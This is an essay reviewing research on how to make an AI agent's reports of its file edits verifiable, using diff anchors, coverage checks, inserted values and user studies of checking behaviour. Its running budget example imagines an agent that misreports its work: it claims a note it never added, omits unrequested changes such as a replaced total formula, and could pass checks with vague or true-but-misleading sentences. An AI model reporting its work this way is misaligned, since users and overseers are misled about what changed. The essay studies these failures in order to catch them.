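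Judging the importance of a detail is harder still. When two models graded the same clinical details without guidance, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, agreement rose to 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details. A physician on the research team reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical and at first agreed about only one, then about six after seeing more context.

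Written criteria could settle some cases in a budget, for example by always classing the replacement of a formula with a fixed number as serious. They would be less useful for the extra 25 on marquee hire, which might be trivial in one budget and need a manager's approval in another. A checker can't determine which applies unless somebody specifies it.

### Do the writer and the checker make the same mistakes?

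A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the agent assumed that Brook Bakery was an old name for Brook Catering, a checker from the same model family might well make the same assumption and approve S2.

There is little direct evidence on whether a second model can catch the errors. Chen and colleagues had models generate several sets of candidate answers and then judge which to keep. The results were no better than a single attempt. This shows that a model can fail to correct its own work, but a different model might have failed too.

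The commit-message test suggests that switching to another company's model solves only part of the problem. The six models came from different developers, yet they all missed the same 1,272 faulty messages. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed only about 20 in common. A manual check found a small share of wrong labels, so a few hundred of the 1,272 may not have been faulty, but the rest are still many more than chance would produce. Some errors are evidently hard for all of these models to catch, especially when the diff lacks the information needed to spot them.

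A checker from another model family is still a sensible choice if it costs about the same. But if two models each miss 10% of errors, both will probably miss the same error well over 1% of the time, which is the rate expected if their misses were independent. The diff is a more independent source than either model for the facts of what changed, because the program that computes it doesn't use a language model.

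## How can each sentence be tied to the change it describes?

To tie a description to a diff, a program can give every change record an identifier and require the model to cite the records behind each sentence. These citations are the anchors, and a product could show each one as a link that opens the old and new values. The whole procedure would work like this:

1. Save the before-state just before the agent starts work.
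2. Save the after-state when the agent finishes, compute the diff, and give each change record an identifier, such as c1.
3. Group the records that belong together.
4. Have the model write a sentence for each group and cite the identifiers of the records it describes.
5. Insert the old and new values from the records, so the model doesn't type them.
6. Test each sentence against the records it cites.
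7. Find any records that no sentence cites.
8. Print those records below the description, using a fixed template.

Step 4 needs a language model, and steps 3 and 6 sometimes benefit from one. A conventional program can do the rest.

Researchers and companies have used most of these steps separately, often for other tasks, such as writing reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on reports of an agent's changes.

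### The two checks

Let D be the set of all change records in the diff. If the description has n sentences, let A₁ be the set of records that the first sentence cites, A₂ the set that the second cites, and so on up to Aₙ. The description has to pass two checks:

- **Support:** for every sentence i, Aᵢ ≠ ∅, and the records in Aᵢ make the sentence true.
- **Coverage:** A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ = D.

The first check means that every sentence must cite at least one record (∅ is the empty set) and be true of all the records it cites. The second means that the cited records, taken together, must be the full diff. If some are missing, the program can calculate the leftover set:

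U = D − (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ)

Step 8 prints U, so the finished report includes every record even when the model's sentences don't.

A program can easily run the coverage check, because it only has to compare two lists of identifiers. But a model can pass the check without telling the user what changed. It could end the budget report with "I made some other small updates" and cite c6 and c7. That sentence is arguably true, and the union now equals D, but the user learns nothing about the marquee or the total.

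Step 6 therefore has to test each citation separately, by asking whether someone with the diff could identify the cited record from the sentence. If not, the program deletes the citation and returns the record to U. When the sentence is vague, a second model would have to decide whether it identifies the record. Fox and colleagues found that asking about one fact at a time helped models catch omissions in clinical notes, which is some reason to expect it to work here.

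*FilingLoop* (2026) and *SWE-Chain* (2026) both use rules of this kind. *SWE-Chain* tests agents on upgrading software packages. To prepare the tasks, a model must assign every hunk (a block of changed lines in a diff) to one or more items in the release notes, to "doc" if the hunk changes only documentation or comments, or to "others" if it matches nothing. The "others" list does the same job as U. *FilingLoop* tests agents that revise company filings in response to reviewers' comments, and requires one written response for each comment.

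### The budget example with anchors

Suppose the model has to add citations to the four sentences in its budget report:

| Sentence | Records cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S1: "I raised all catering rates by 5%." | c1, c2, c3 | Passes |
| S2: "I corrected the spelling of supplier names." | c4, c5 | Appears with the old and new names |
| S3: "I added a note dating the new rates." | None | Fails |
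| S4: "I checked the totals." | None | Appears as an unverified claim about an action |

S1 passes by arithmetic. For each record it cites, the program tests whether

new value = 1.05 × old value

and this holds for 40.00 and 42.00, 36.00 and 37.80, and 52.00 and 54.60. The word "all" needs another test. A fourth catering rate that the agent forgot to raise would have no change record, so the program has to look up the catering rows in the before-state and confirm that there are only three.

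The program can't check S2 with arithmetic, so it prints the old and new names next to the sentence. A user who knows the suppliers can then see that "Brook Bakery" was not a misspelling of "Brook Catering". A second model might catch this too.

S3 fails because no record shows a new note. The model can't make S3 pass by inventing a record, c8, because the program would find that c8 doesn't exist. Citing c1 wouldn't work either, since c1 is a change to a rate.

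S4 needs an exception to the support check, because a true claim about an action may have no change record. The product has to define this exception strictly, because adding a note is also an action and a loose definition would let S3 through. A sensible rule is to require a record for any sentence that reports a change to the file, and to allow only other claims to appear with the "not verified" label. If the product keeps a transcript, it could link S4 to the relevant tool call.

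The leftover set is {c1, …, c7} − {c1, …, c5} = {c6, c7}. The user would see something like this:

- I raised all catering rates by 5%. *(40.00 → 42.00; 36.00 → 37.80; 52.00 → 54.60)*
- I corrected the spelling of supplier names. *(Brook Ctg → Brook Catering; Brook Bakery → Brook Catering)*
- I checked the totals. *(Action, not verified)*
- **Changes not described above**
  - Marquee hire: 500 → 525
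  - Total: formula that adds up the costs → fixed number

This is still short enough to read in under a minute, and it contains the evidence for all three problems in the budget.

Silently deleting S3 could be a mistake, because a user who had asked for a note would need to know that it's missing. The product could replace S3 with "The agent reported adding a note, but the comparison found none", which is accurate even if the note is somewhere the program didn't look.

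### Recording the agent's edits

The before-state must be copied immediately before the agent starts work, or the diff will mix the user's changes with the agent's. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a tool that keeps the two separate in text documents. The user types a request into the document beside the passage it concerns, and the agent edits a separate working copy. If the document has changed since the last recorded version, Reactant saves that difference separately and marks it as coming from outside the tool. If someone changes the real document while the agent is working, Reactant does not install the agent's version.

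The agent then has to declare each edit, giving its exact position and text. In one example, it proofreads the sentence "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." It declares that it changed "recieved" to "received", added "the" before "report" and deleted the repeated "the". A conventional program checks these declarations against the saved copies, then checks that the declared edits and the unchanged text together reproduce the after-state. If the agent had also changed "yesterday" to "today" without declaring it, the second check would fail.

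This is a coverage check on an agent's account of its own edits, and it's probably the closest existing system to the procedure above. But the account is a list of edits, so the check doesn't test any sentences. Some of the list also has to be taken on trust, because correcting a word can produce the same two copies as deleting it and writing a new one, and the program can't confirm which the agent did.

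There is little evidence yet on how much Reactant helps. Three of Xiao's academic colleagues used it for more than four months and each made at least 100 requests. One of them traced a puzzling passage in a student's paper to a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change a second file. Xiao did not compare Reactant with ordinary version histories.

Another approach is to have the model propose each edit before anything changes. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, a text editor in which the model must supply the exact original text and its replacement. The program discards the proposal if the original text isn't in the document. Otherwise it computes a word-by-word diff and shows it in place, so the user can accept or dismiss the edit without relying on the model's description of it.

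The researchers tested InkSync with 35 people who were customizing travel emails, and deliberately made it suggest some false information, such as recommendations that were wrong for the destination. Without extra help, participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails. This rose to 43.5% when the editor warned them about edits that added new information and suggested web searches to check them. With a separate audit of the finished email as well, people prevented or detected 73%.

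These results measure how well people caught false facts, so they don't show whether people understood the changes. The task without help also seems to have come first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A finding more directly useful for change reports is that the model flagged which edits added new information, and its flags agreed with the researchers' labels for 97.5% of 200 edits. A model could perhaps flag edits that change a price or a deadline just as reliably.

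### Grouping the records

A program can also group changes by how parts of the material depend on each other. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges code changes in a tree that shows which functions call which. In a small study, participants used the tree to divide a pull request into parts. One participant found two main units, which created tables for two database systems. With GitHub's ordinary view, participants had to piece together an overview from the list of files.

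Formulas give spreadsheets a similar structure. In the budget, the original total depended on the catering rates and the marquee hire, so the program could show c1, c2, c3 and c6 under c7. A user who opened that group would see that four costs had gone up and that the total no longer depended on any of them.

A model can also do the grouping. In *Beyond Summaries* (2026), a model chooses labels for each hunk from a fixed list instead of writing a free-form summary. It can process one hunk at a time, a whole file, or all the changes together. Fixed labels suit the procedure because a program can check that every hunk has a label, though not that the label is right.

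Grouping by purpose is harder because one edit can have several purposes. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on why people edit text, points out that most work assigns only one to each edit. Suppose an agent rewrites a contract's payment clause in simpler language and shortens the deadline from 30 days to 14. If the program stores the rewritten clause as one record, the sentence "I simplified the payment clause" would cite that record and pass both checks, even though it omits the new deadline.

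The coverage check is only as detailed as the records, so the program should store the new deadline separately from the rest of the clause. It should also let several sentences cite the same record, which the notation allows because a record can belong to more than one of the sets A₁ to Aₙ.

### Writing sentences from the records

The order of the work matters. If the model writes first and looks for evidence afterwards, it may write something that no record supports. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed this order. Their method has three steps:

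1. The model selects relevant passages from the source documents.
2. It puts the passages into groups, each of which will become one sentence.
3. It writes each sentence from its group, with the earlier sentences in view.

The passages in each group then serve as the citations for that sentence. The researchers tried this on summaries of several documents and on long answers to questions. They compared it with a method called ALCE, in which the model writes and cites at the same time but can cite only whole documents. People then judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence:

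| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries | Attribute first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers | ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers | Attribute first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Checking was much faster with both kinds of text, since people had far less to read. The results for support were mixed, partly because a short passage is less likely than a whole document to support everything in a sentence. Of the 109 sentences judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the cited passage. The model had evidently picked up extra details from the surrounding text, even though it was supposed to write from the selected passages.

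The same thing could happen with a diff. A model describing c1 might include a detail from c2, so the program still has to test each sentence after the model writes it. Giving the model only the records for the current sentence would reduce the risk, but it might make the report choppier. When Slobodkin and colleagues hid the earlier sentences from the model, about 30% of the sentences they examined fitted together less well. A compromise is to show the model its earlier sentences but only the records for the current one.

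In this method, the model starts by selecting what to include, because a summary is supposed to leave out unimportant material. That step doesn't suit a change report, where the program should put every record into a group and then let the model decide how briefly to describe each one.

#### Inserting the values

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, developed a way to stop a model from mistyping values. In their method, SymGen, the model writes a reference wherever a value should go, and a program replaces it with the value from the data. For the budget, the model might write:

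Marquee hire rose from {c6.old} to {c6.new}.

The program would turn this into "Marquee hire rose from 500 to 525." The user can then hover over either number to see where it came from.

A reference can also include a calculation. In one basketball report, the model added two quarter scores to get the half-time score. A calculation would help with S1, because "5%" isn't in any change record. The model could write a reference to c1's new value divided by its old value, and the program would work out the percentage.

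In a test on 20 basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right statistic. But depending on the model and prompt, up to 4% of the texts in two tests contained a reference that the program couldn't fill in. A program can detect these failures and prompt the model again.

SymGen's reader study is less encouraging. The researchers asked 60 people to decide whether reports of basketball games matched the statistics, after introducing errors into some reports by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. When people could hover over the numbers to see their sources, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at finding the errors. In a change report, anchors might likewise save time without helping people catch more mistakes.

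The words around a value can also be wrong. "Marquee hire fell from {c6.old} to {c6.new}" could produce "Marquee hire fell from 500 to 525", in which both values are correct but the verb is wrong. A program could catch this by comparing the numbers whenever a sentence contains a word such as "rose" or "fell". A sentence such as "I made a minor adjustment to marquee hire" would be harder to check.

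#### Marking what the program has checked

A model might ignore the instructions and type a number anyway. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a safeguard for answers based on official statistics. The model has to attach an identifier to each number. The software that displays the answer then looks up the official value and marks the number "verified" only if it matches. A number with no identifier appears without a mark. Because the display software adds the marks, the model can't create one by typing a tick or the word "verified".

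What counts as a match depends on the product's rules, which can require the exact value, allow rounding, accept other ways of writing the same number, or allow a margin when the text includes a word such as "about". If economic growth was 5.7%, a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers would verify "6%". This might be fine in a news story, but a budget report should require exact prices, because the same rule would verify "38" for the second catering rate, which is 37.80.

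Solatorio proves from these rules that a number can receive the mark only if it matches a stored value. But if a model often omits identifiers, its answers will be full of unmarked numbers, and users may conclude that the system is unreliable. For a change report, the program can be stricter and reject any sentence that contains a typed number, then have the model rewrite it.

### Listing what the model leaves out

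Some products already link descriptions to changes without checking that the description is complete. GitHub's pull request summaries contain a short overview and a list of key changes, each linked to the lines of code that changed. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024) examines an early version that could also produce a "walkthrough" listing changes with links to the code. GitHub warns that it has seen summaries of large pull requests cover only the first 30 files. A reader could check every link in such a summary, find them all correct, and still not learn that other files had changed.

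A program could catch this by comparing the files the summary links to with those in the diff. It could also detect outdated summaries. GitHub's summaries don't update automatically when a programmer adds more changes, so an old summary can appear above a newer diff. A report should therefore record which two saved copies it describes and show a warning if the file has changed since.

In *Automatic Summary of Code Contributions*, Bretting (2026) takes more care over completeness. Bretting's tool helps programmers catch up on a project, for example after a vacation. A conventional program lists every pull request that meets the user's filters and links each one to its diff. A model then summarizes each one and ranks them by importance. If the model leaves any out of its ranking, the program adds them at the end. If a pull request is too large for the model to read, the program uses the original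 description instead.

Bretting tried the tool on ten pull requests from one project. It took 96 seconds and cost about two cents, and a manual comparison with GitHub confirmed that the list was complete. Bretting did not test the tool with readers. The guarantee covers only whole pull requests, and Bretting acknowledges that the model can still omit a change within one of them.

The procedure at the start of this section would combine links as precise as GitHub's with a list as complete as Bretting's. GitHub's list can be incomplete, and a single entry in Bretting's can cover hundreds of lines.

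### How much has anyone tested on change reports?

| Part of the procedure | Source | Tested on | Tested on change reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account for every edit | Xiao | Three colleagues' documents | Only with lists of edits, and without a comparison |
| Print what the model leaves out | Bretting | Ten pull requests | Yes, for whole pull requests |
| Show a computed diff for each proposed edit | Laban and colleagues | Travel emails | No; the main test measured false facts |
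| Choose the evidence before writing | Slobodkin and colleagues | Summaries and answers | No |
| Insert values by reference | Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Mainly reports based on data | No |

The untested parts should transfer fairly well, because a list of change records is simple structured data. Inserting 525 from c6 is easier than finding the right statistic in a large basketball table. SymGen's results also come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models probably follow instructions about references more reliably.

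Tests of the wording are less certain to work, because no study has measured how often a program or second model would wrongly approve an anchored sentence about a budget or contract.

### What does the procedure guarantee?

If the program works correctly, the following are true whatever the model writes:

- Every identifier in the report belongs to a real change record.
- Every inserted value matches its record.
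- Every record appears in the report, either beside a sentence or in the list of changes not described.

These guarantees cover only the features the program compared. They also hold only if the agent can't alter the saved copies or the list of records, so the product should store both where the agent can't write.

The third guarantee holds only if the product displays the records. A link labeled "200 changes" leads to all of them, but the user has to open it to see them.

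The program can't guarantee good wording, grouping or emphasis. A report could open with a long paragraph about the catering rates, list the lost formula last among 60 small entries, and still pass both checks.

### Hard cases

#### One exception among 200 changes

Suppose an agent updates a price list and reports "I raised all 200 rates by 5%," citing the 200 records. The rate rose by 5% in 199 of them but fell from 80 to 48 in the other. A user who opened ten records at random would have a 5% chance of finding the exception (10 ÷ 200).

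A program can test all 200 records almost instantly. When it finds the exception, it should have the model change the sentence to "I raised 199 rates by 5%" and print the remaining record separately. This is better than rejecting the whole sentence, which usefully summarizes the other 199 changes.

The test needs a small margin for rounding. A rate of 36.33 would become 38.1465, so a new rate of 38.15 should pass. A margin of half a cent is enough, but 1% would be too loose because it would accept 1,059 where the correct figure was 1,050.

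Text is more difficult because there is no formula to test. If the sentence were "I corrected the spelling of 200 supplier names", the program could combine identical replacements and show how often each occurred:

| Old name | New name | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Brook Ctg | Brook Catering | 199 |
| Brook Bakery | Brook Catering | 1 |

The exception is now easy to see. But if the agent had corrected 200 different names, this table would have 200 rows, and a person or a second model would have to judge each one.

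#### A true sentence that misleads

Suppose the agent had also written "The total now shows the correct amount" and cited c7. The sentence is true, because the fixed number equals the current total, and a checker might well accept it as a description of c7. The program would then remove c7 from the list of undescribed changes. If the model had left c7 out, the program would have printed "formula → fixed number" in plain view. The user would therefore be worse off with the sentence than without it if the old and new values appeared only when the user opened the anchor.

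To prevent this, the program should always print serious changes, such as lost formulas and deleted rows, in full, even when a sentence cites them.

"I raised four rates by 5%" would also be true if it cited c1, c2, c3 and c6, but it wouldn't tell the user that one of the four was outside the request. A second set of links, from changes to requests, would help here. In *FilingLoop*, each edit has to list the reviewers' comments that it responds to. For the budget, the program could number the user's two instructions and have the model assign each record to one of them or to neither:

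| Instruction | Records |
|---|---|
| Raise the catering rates by 5% | c1, c2, c3 |
| Correct the supplier names | c4, c5 |
| Neither | c6, c7 |

The report could then list c6 and c7 under "Changes you did not ask for". If the model wrongly assigned c6 to the first instruction, the user would see marquee hire listed under catering, which is a fairly obvious mistake.

#### Stated purposes

An agent might write "I raised the catering rates by 5% to match the caterer's new price list." The change records support only the 5% increase, so a tick beside the whole sentence could make the user think that the program had also checked the reason for it. Solatorio similarly warns that readers may take verified numbers as a sign that the whole answer is right.

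The product can split the sentence in two, showing "Catering rates rose by 5%" with its anchors and putting the rest under a label such as "Agent's stated reason". If the agent opened a price list, the product could also link the reason to it. Reactant saves the user's exact request with each change, which is good evidence of what the user asked for. But as Xiao notes, this doesn't show that the agent understood the request.

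#### Links added afterwards

Sometimes the description already exists, perhaps because the agent comes from another company and the product can't control how it writes. Someone then has to match the finished sentences to the diff, as Ruan and colleagues' annotators did for revisions to scientific papers.

The simplest automatic method is to search the text for values that appear in the data. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried this on the basketball reports, only 35–46% of the resulting links were right. The same number often appears in many places in a table, and matching the value doesn't show which one a sentence refers to. The budget has the same problem because "Brook Catering" is the new value in both c4 and c5.

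Links that rely on quoted text can be ambiguous because the same text may appear more than once in a document. *FilingLoop* rejects edits that quote repeated text. *AnchoredAI* (2025), a system that attaches a model's comments to passages in a draft, expands an ambiguous quotation to the whole sentence, then to the paragraph or section if necessary. Identifiers from a diff avoid the problem because each belongs to only one record.

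A model could add links more accurately than a text search, because it can use the meaning of the sentence. But if its instructions require a record for every sentence, it might link S3 to c1, c2 and c3, since the imaginary note is about the new rates. The instructions should therefore allow "no matching record" as an answer, and the program should still run both checks.

There is less evidence for this approach than for writing the references from the start. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also had models write ordinary text first and then add references. GPT-4 could do this without much loss of quality, but GPT-3.5 was unreliable. The accuracy of more than 99.5% comes from the version in which the model wrote the references along with the text.

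## What do readers understand and check?

Readers can misunderstand what happened even when a report lists every change, because people skim lists and don't open links. The experiments on how people read accounts of an AI's edits are small, and most of the participants were students or programmers. Larger studies of search engines, chatbots and tools that advise on decisions show how often people look at evidence, but their participants were not checking changes to their own files.

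### Following a spreadsheet agent's work

Sabouri and colleagues ran two user studies of their spreadsheet agent, PISTA. In the first, eight people used an early version to plan restocking orders for a food warehouse. The agent paused after each step, described the step in plain language and highlighted the cells it had affected.

Participants had both a description and a rough diff, and they liked being able to follow the work. But the highlighting didn't show the logic behind the new values, and it overwhelmed people when one step changed many cells. One participant said the descriptions didn't explain why the agent had picked one option over others, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should check.

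The researchers then redesigned the agent, and the finished version pauses only when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows an explanation, the formula, the cells that the formula reads and the cells it fills. The display is a semantic diff, so a formula that fills 500 cells appears only once.

In the second study, 16 people completed one task with PISTA and another with a baseline agent that made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. One task was to look up product prices and fill in a price column, and the other was to calculate expected revenue and deal with duplicate entries. Afterwards, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the points in each explanation, such as steps, formulas, reasons, errors and specific cells.

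| Average result | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Share of subtasks completed | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People could say more about the agent's work after using PISTA, but they completed about the same share of the task. Their richer explanations are good evidence that they noticed more, but weaker evidence of understanding, because the score counts what people mentioned and PISTA had given them formulas and reasons they could repeat. The count of problems also includes some that PISTA detected for them.

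Only six of the 16 participants used the formula view, although people in the first study had asked for one. Ten used the explanations, and 15 used branching, which lets a user go back to a step and try a different version. These figures come from interaction logs, which may miss people who read a formula without clicking.

The study can't isolate the effect of the display, because the baseline had none of PISTA's features. PISTA users also saw an editable plan, corrected single steps, compared alternatives and received suggested questions. The pauses could also account for the richer explanations, since they gave people time to think about each change. To test the display alone, researchers would have to keep the agent and its edits the same and vary only what the reader sees.

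Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's work as it happens, and that better reports afterwards are not enough. That may be right, but they didn't test a better report. The baseline's summary came without a list of old and new values or links to the changes.

The participants were also unlike many of the people who will use such agents. They were 21 to 31 years old, and all had used Excel. Twelve were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. More than two-thirds said they double-check AI calculations by hand, so they were probably more careful than a typical office worker approving a budget.

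### Highlighted edits in documents

Many office workers know diffs as tracked changes, the marks that a word processor puts on inserted and deleted text. TreeWriter, an editor for long documents, shows a similar view before it applies an AI edit, with the original text on the left, the proposed text on the right, and the differences highlighted.

In *TreeWriter*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a writing tool of the same name with 12 students, including some from law and chemistry. Each student edited a 4,000-word article and wrote a short essay, once with TreeWriter and once with Google Docs and its Gemini assistant. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One said the highlighting saved time and effort. Another asked to use a separate diff tool while working in Google Docs.

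Yet many of them said they often accepted the AI's edits without looking closely. People can evidently value a diff without reading it, perhaps because they like knowing they can check the changes.

The study doesn't show how much this matters, because the researchers didn't plant errors or count the edits that people approved unread. They acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged participants to focus on finishing. The students also had little to lose if a practice article contained a mistake, while someone approving a contract would have a stronger reason to check the edits.

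Readers do notice some changes of meaning. One student saw that the AI had turned a discussion of plagiarism into one about cheating. The student was writing the essay and knew what it was supposed to say, which probably helped. A person who asks an agent to update somebody else's contract won't have that advantage.

Eight researchers also used TreeWriter for two months to write a review paper and two grant applications together. One found it hard to tell which text the AI had written in sections that colleagues had worked on. If highlighting disappears once somebody approves an edit, the next reader can't use it to identify the AI's text and may assume that a colleague checked that text.

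Developers may keep an agent's edit without reading it. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) compares the lines that agents added to software documentation with the lines that people later deleted. In 41 of the 119 files, people deleted nothing. The agents may have written good text, or the developers may have barely looked at it, and a count of deleted lines doesn't show which.

### Using a description to check an edit

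A diff is hard to use if the reader doesn't understand the notation. *NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that summarizes a piece of code in plain language for programmers. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the code it describes. After an edit, the tool updates the summary and marks the words that changed.

The reader therefore sees a diff of the description. For the event budget, the summary might first read "The total adds up the costs". After the agent's edit, the tool would cross out "adds up the costs" and insert "is a fixed number", which somebody who has never written a formula could understand. The summary also describes how the budget works now, whereas an agent's report usually describes what the agent did.

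A study with 20 experienced programmers compared NaturalEdit with a baseline version that had one fixed summary, no links and no help with editing the summary. Participants got 95.0% of the work right with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with the baseline, in about 20 minutes each. For help with checking changes, they rated NaturalEdit 6 out of 7 and the baseline 4.

After the AI changed the code, participants' most common next action was to inspect a link between the summary and the code (44 of 68 times). They only had to move the mouse to do this, and the code was already on the screen.

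Readers relied on the summaries less for visual changes, which they could check by looking at the result. They needed the summaries more for calculations, where a program can run normally and still do the wrong thing. Spreadsheet users are in a similar position, since they can see a new font but a total can look the same after losing its formula.

Like PISTA, NaturalEdit differed from its baseline in several ways at once. All its participants could also read the code behind the summary, so their results don't show how well a budget holder would do with the summary alone.

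A summary can miss an important change. When the researchers tested the underlying method on coding benchmarks, most errors arose because a summary had left out or simplified an important detail, such as a boundary condition. For example, if a discount starts to apply "at 100 guests" instead of "above 100 guests", a summary that mentions only "a discount for large groups" will stay the same. Incidental rewording can also make important changes hard to spot. Two experts rated how well the marked-up summaries made these changes stand out, and the most detailed paragraphs scored lowest, at 3.75 out of 5, because so many words had changed.

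### Linking a summary to its source

The best evidence on people who don't program comes from medical records. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) placed AI-written summaries beside the original doctors' notes. When a reader hovered over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lit up.

The study had 21 participants, one of whom didn't finish. Their median age was 60, and 16 came from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. They answered questions about other patients' notes and had links for half of the questions. Some summaries contained false statements that GPT-4 had actually generated, and doctors had checked the other summaries. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones.

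| Type of summary | Correct with links | Correct without links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained false statements | 70% | 12.5% |
| Checked by doctors | 90% | 75% |

Readers answered about 28 of 40 questions about the flawed summaries correctly with links, compared with five of 40 without. The links also cut the average time for those questions from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. The difference for the checked summaries was not statistically significant.

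This is a large effect for such a simple feature, and the participants were much more like ordinary users than the programmers in the NaturalEdit study were. But the researchers wrote the questions so that readers had to notice and resolve a conflict between the summary and the note, which gave them a reason to look at particular passages. A user who receives a routine report that an agent has updated the budget may have no such reason.

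Participants were about as confident in their answers without links as with links, even though most of their answers without links were wrong. People who had misread a flawed summary had no sense that they needed to check further.

In the last part of each session, participants read one of their own medical notes however they liked. Six started with the summary and used the links to find details, and three of them went through every link. Five started with the note and used the links when they needed help. Only two used links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was accurate. Most participants seem to have used the links as a reading aid, although they could still find an error that way.

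The links can also show what the summary omits. A reader could hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covered, so the unhighlighted passages were the ones it left out. Two participants complained that the summary didn't explain passages they wanted to understand. A list of undescribed changes, like the one in the previous section, shows omissions without the reader having to press a key.

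The links themselves were not perfect. Doctors reviewed 159 of them and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

### Do people open the evidence?

Nobody in the medical study could answer well without looking at the source. To find out what people do when checking is optional, we have to turn to search engines and chatbots. The rates there are low:

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
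|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary | Visits in which the user clicked a link in the summary | 1% |
| Chatbot answers with citations | Answers for which the reader checked a citation | 10% |
| Answers from nine chatbots | Hovering over references, for the chatbot with the highest rate | About 22% |
| Answers from nine chatbots | Clicking on references, for the chatbot with the highest rate | About 12% |

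The first figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the browsing records of 900 US adults. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports Google's objection that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Pew probably missed some clicks, because it had to repeat the searches the following month to see what the summaries contained, and it recorded at most three links from each. But even if it missed four out of five clicks, the true rate would be only 5%.

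A stronger objection is that many search summaries aren't worth checking. Someone who looks up a film's release date loses little if the summary is wrong.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers, without mentioning the references. The task gave participants a reason to check the references, but they hovered over or clicked them less than 25% of the time on every system. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Some may have read the name of a source without moving the mouse, which the researchers couldn't record.

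Most of the 1,000 US chatbot users surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said they verify answers at least some of the time, usually by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. This is compatible with the low click rates, because a person can check a medical answer carefully and ignore the links in the next 20 answers.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to change reports. Users should check more often, because they have more at stake in their own budget than in a typical search and can read an old and new value in seconds, while a web page may take minutes. But someone who gets several accurate reports a day may well stop opening the links. I expect rates well above 1%, but it would be unwise to design a product that is safe only if most users open most links.

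### When is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They tested this with 731 people in five experiments that used mazes.

Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a careful participant could catch the mistake by following the route.

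In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the route. Following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size alone. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check or when they earned more for being right.

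Earlier researchers often found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting bad advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. This may also help explain why links in SymGen's basketball reports saved time but didn't help people catch errors. Finding a score in a table is fairly easy even without a link, unlike finding one fact in a doctor's jargon.

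The argument can be put as a rough rule. A reader will check a sentence if

p × L > c

where p is the chance, in the reader's opinion, that checking would reveal an error, L is the cost of missing that error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the budget holder thinks there is a 5% chance that a sentence hides a $25 mistake. Checking is worth 0.05 × $25 = $1.25. If their time costs $30 an hour, they should spend up to two and a half minutes on it. Finding the right cells in a large workbook could take longer, but reading "500 → 525" beside the sentence would take a few seconds.

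People don't do this calculation, and they may judge p and L badly. The rule also doesn't cover omissions, which have no sentence to check. But it helps show how a link could have opposite effects. The link lowers c, which encourages checking, but it also lowers p if it makes the report look more trustworthy. If the reader's estimate of p fell from 5% to 0.2%, checking would be worth only five cents, or six seconds of their time, and they might not bother even with a link.

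### Can links create false confidence?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations can raise trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

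People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. They trusted answers with relevant citations more than answers with random ones, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, which is the 10% in the table above. Pointing at a citation to see its web address counted as a check.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The researchers expected this because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so the pattern doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

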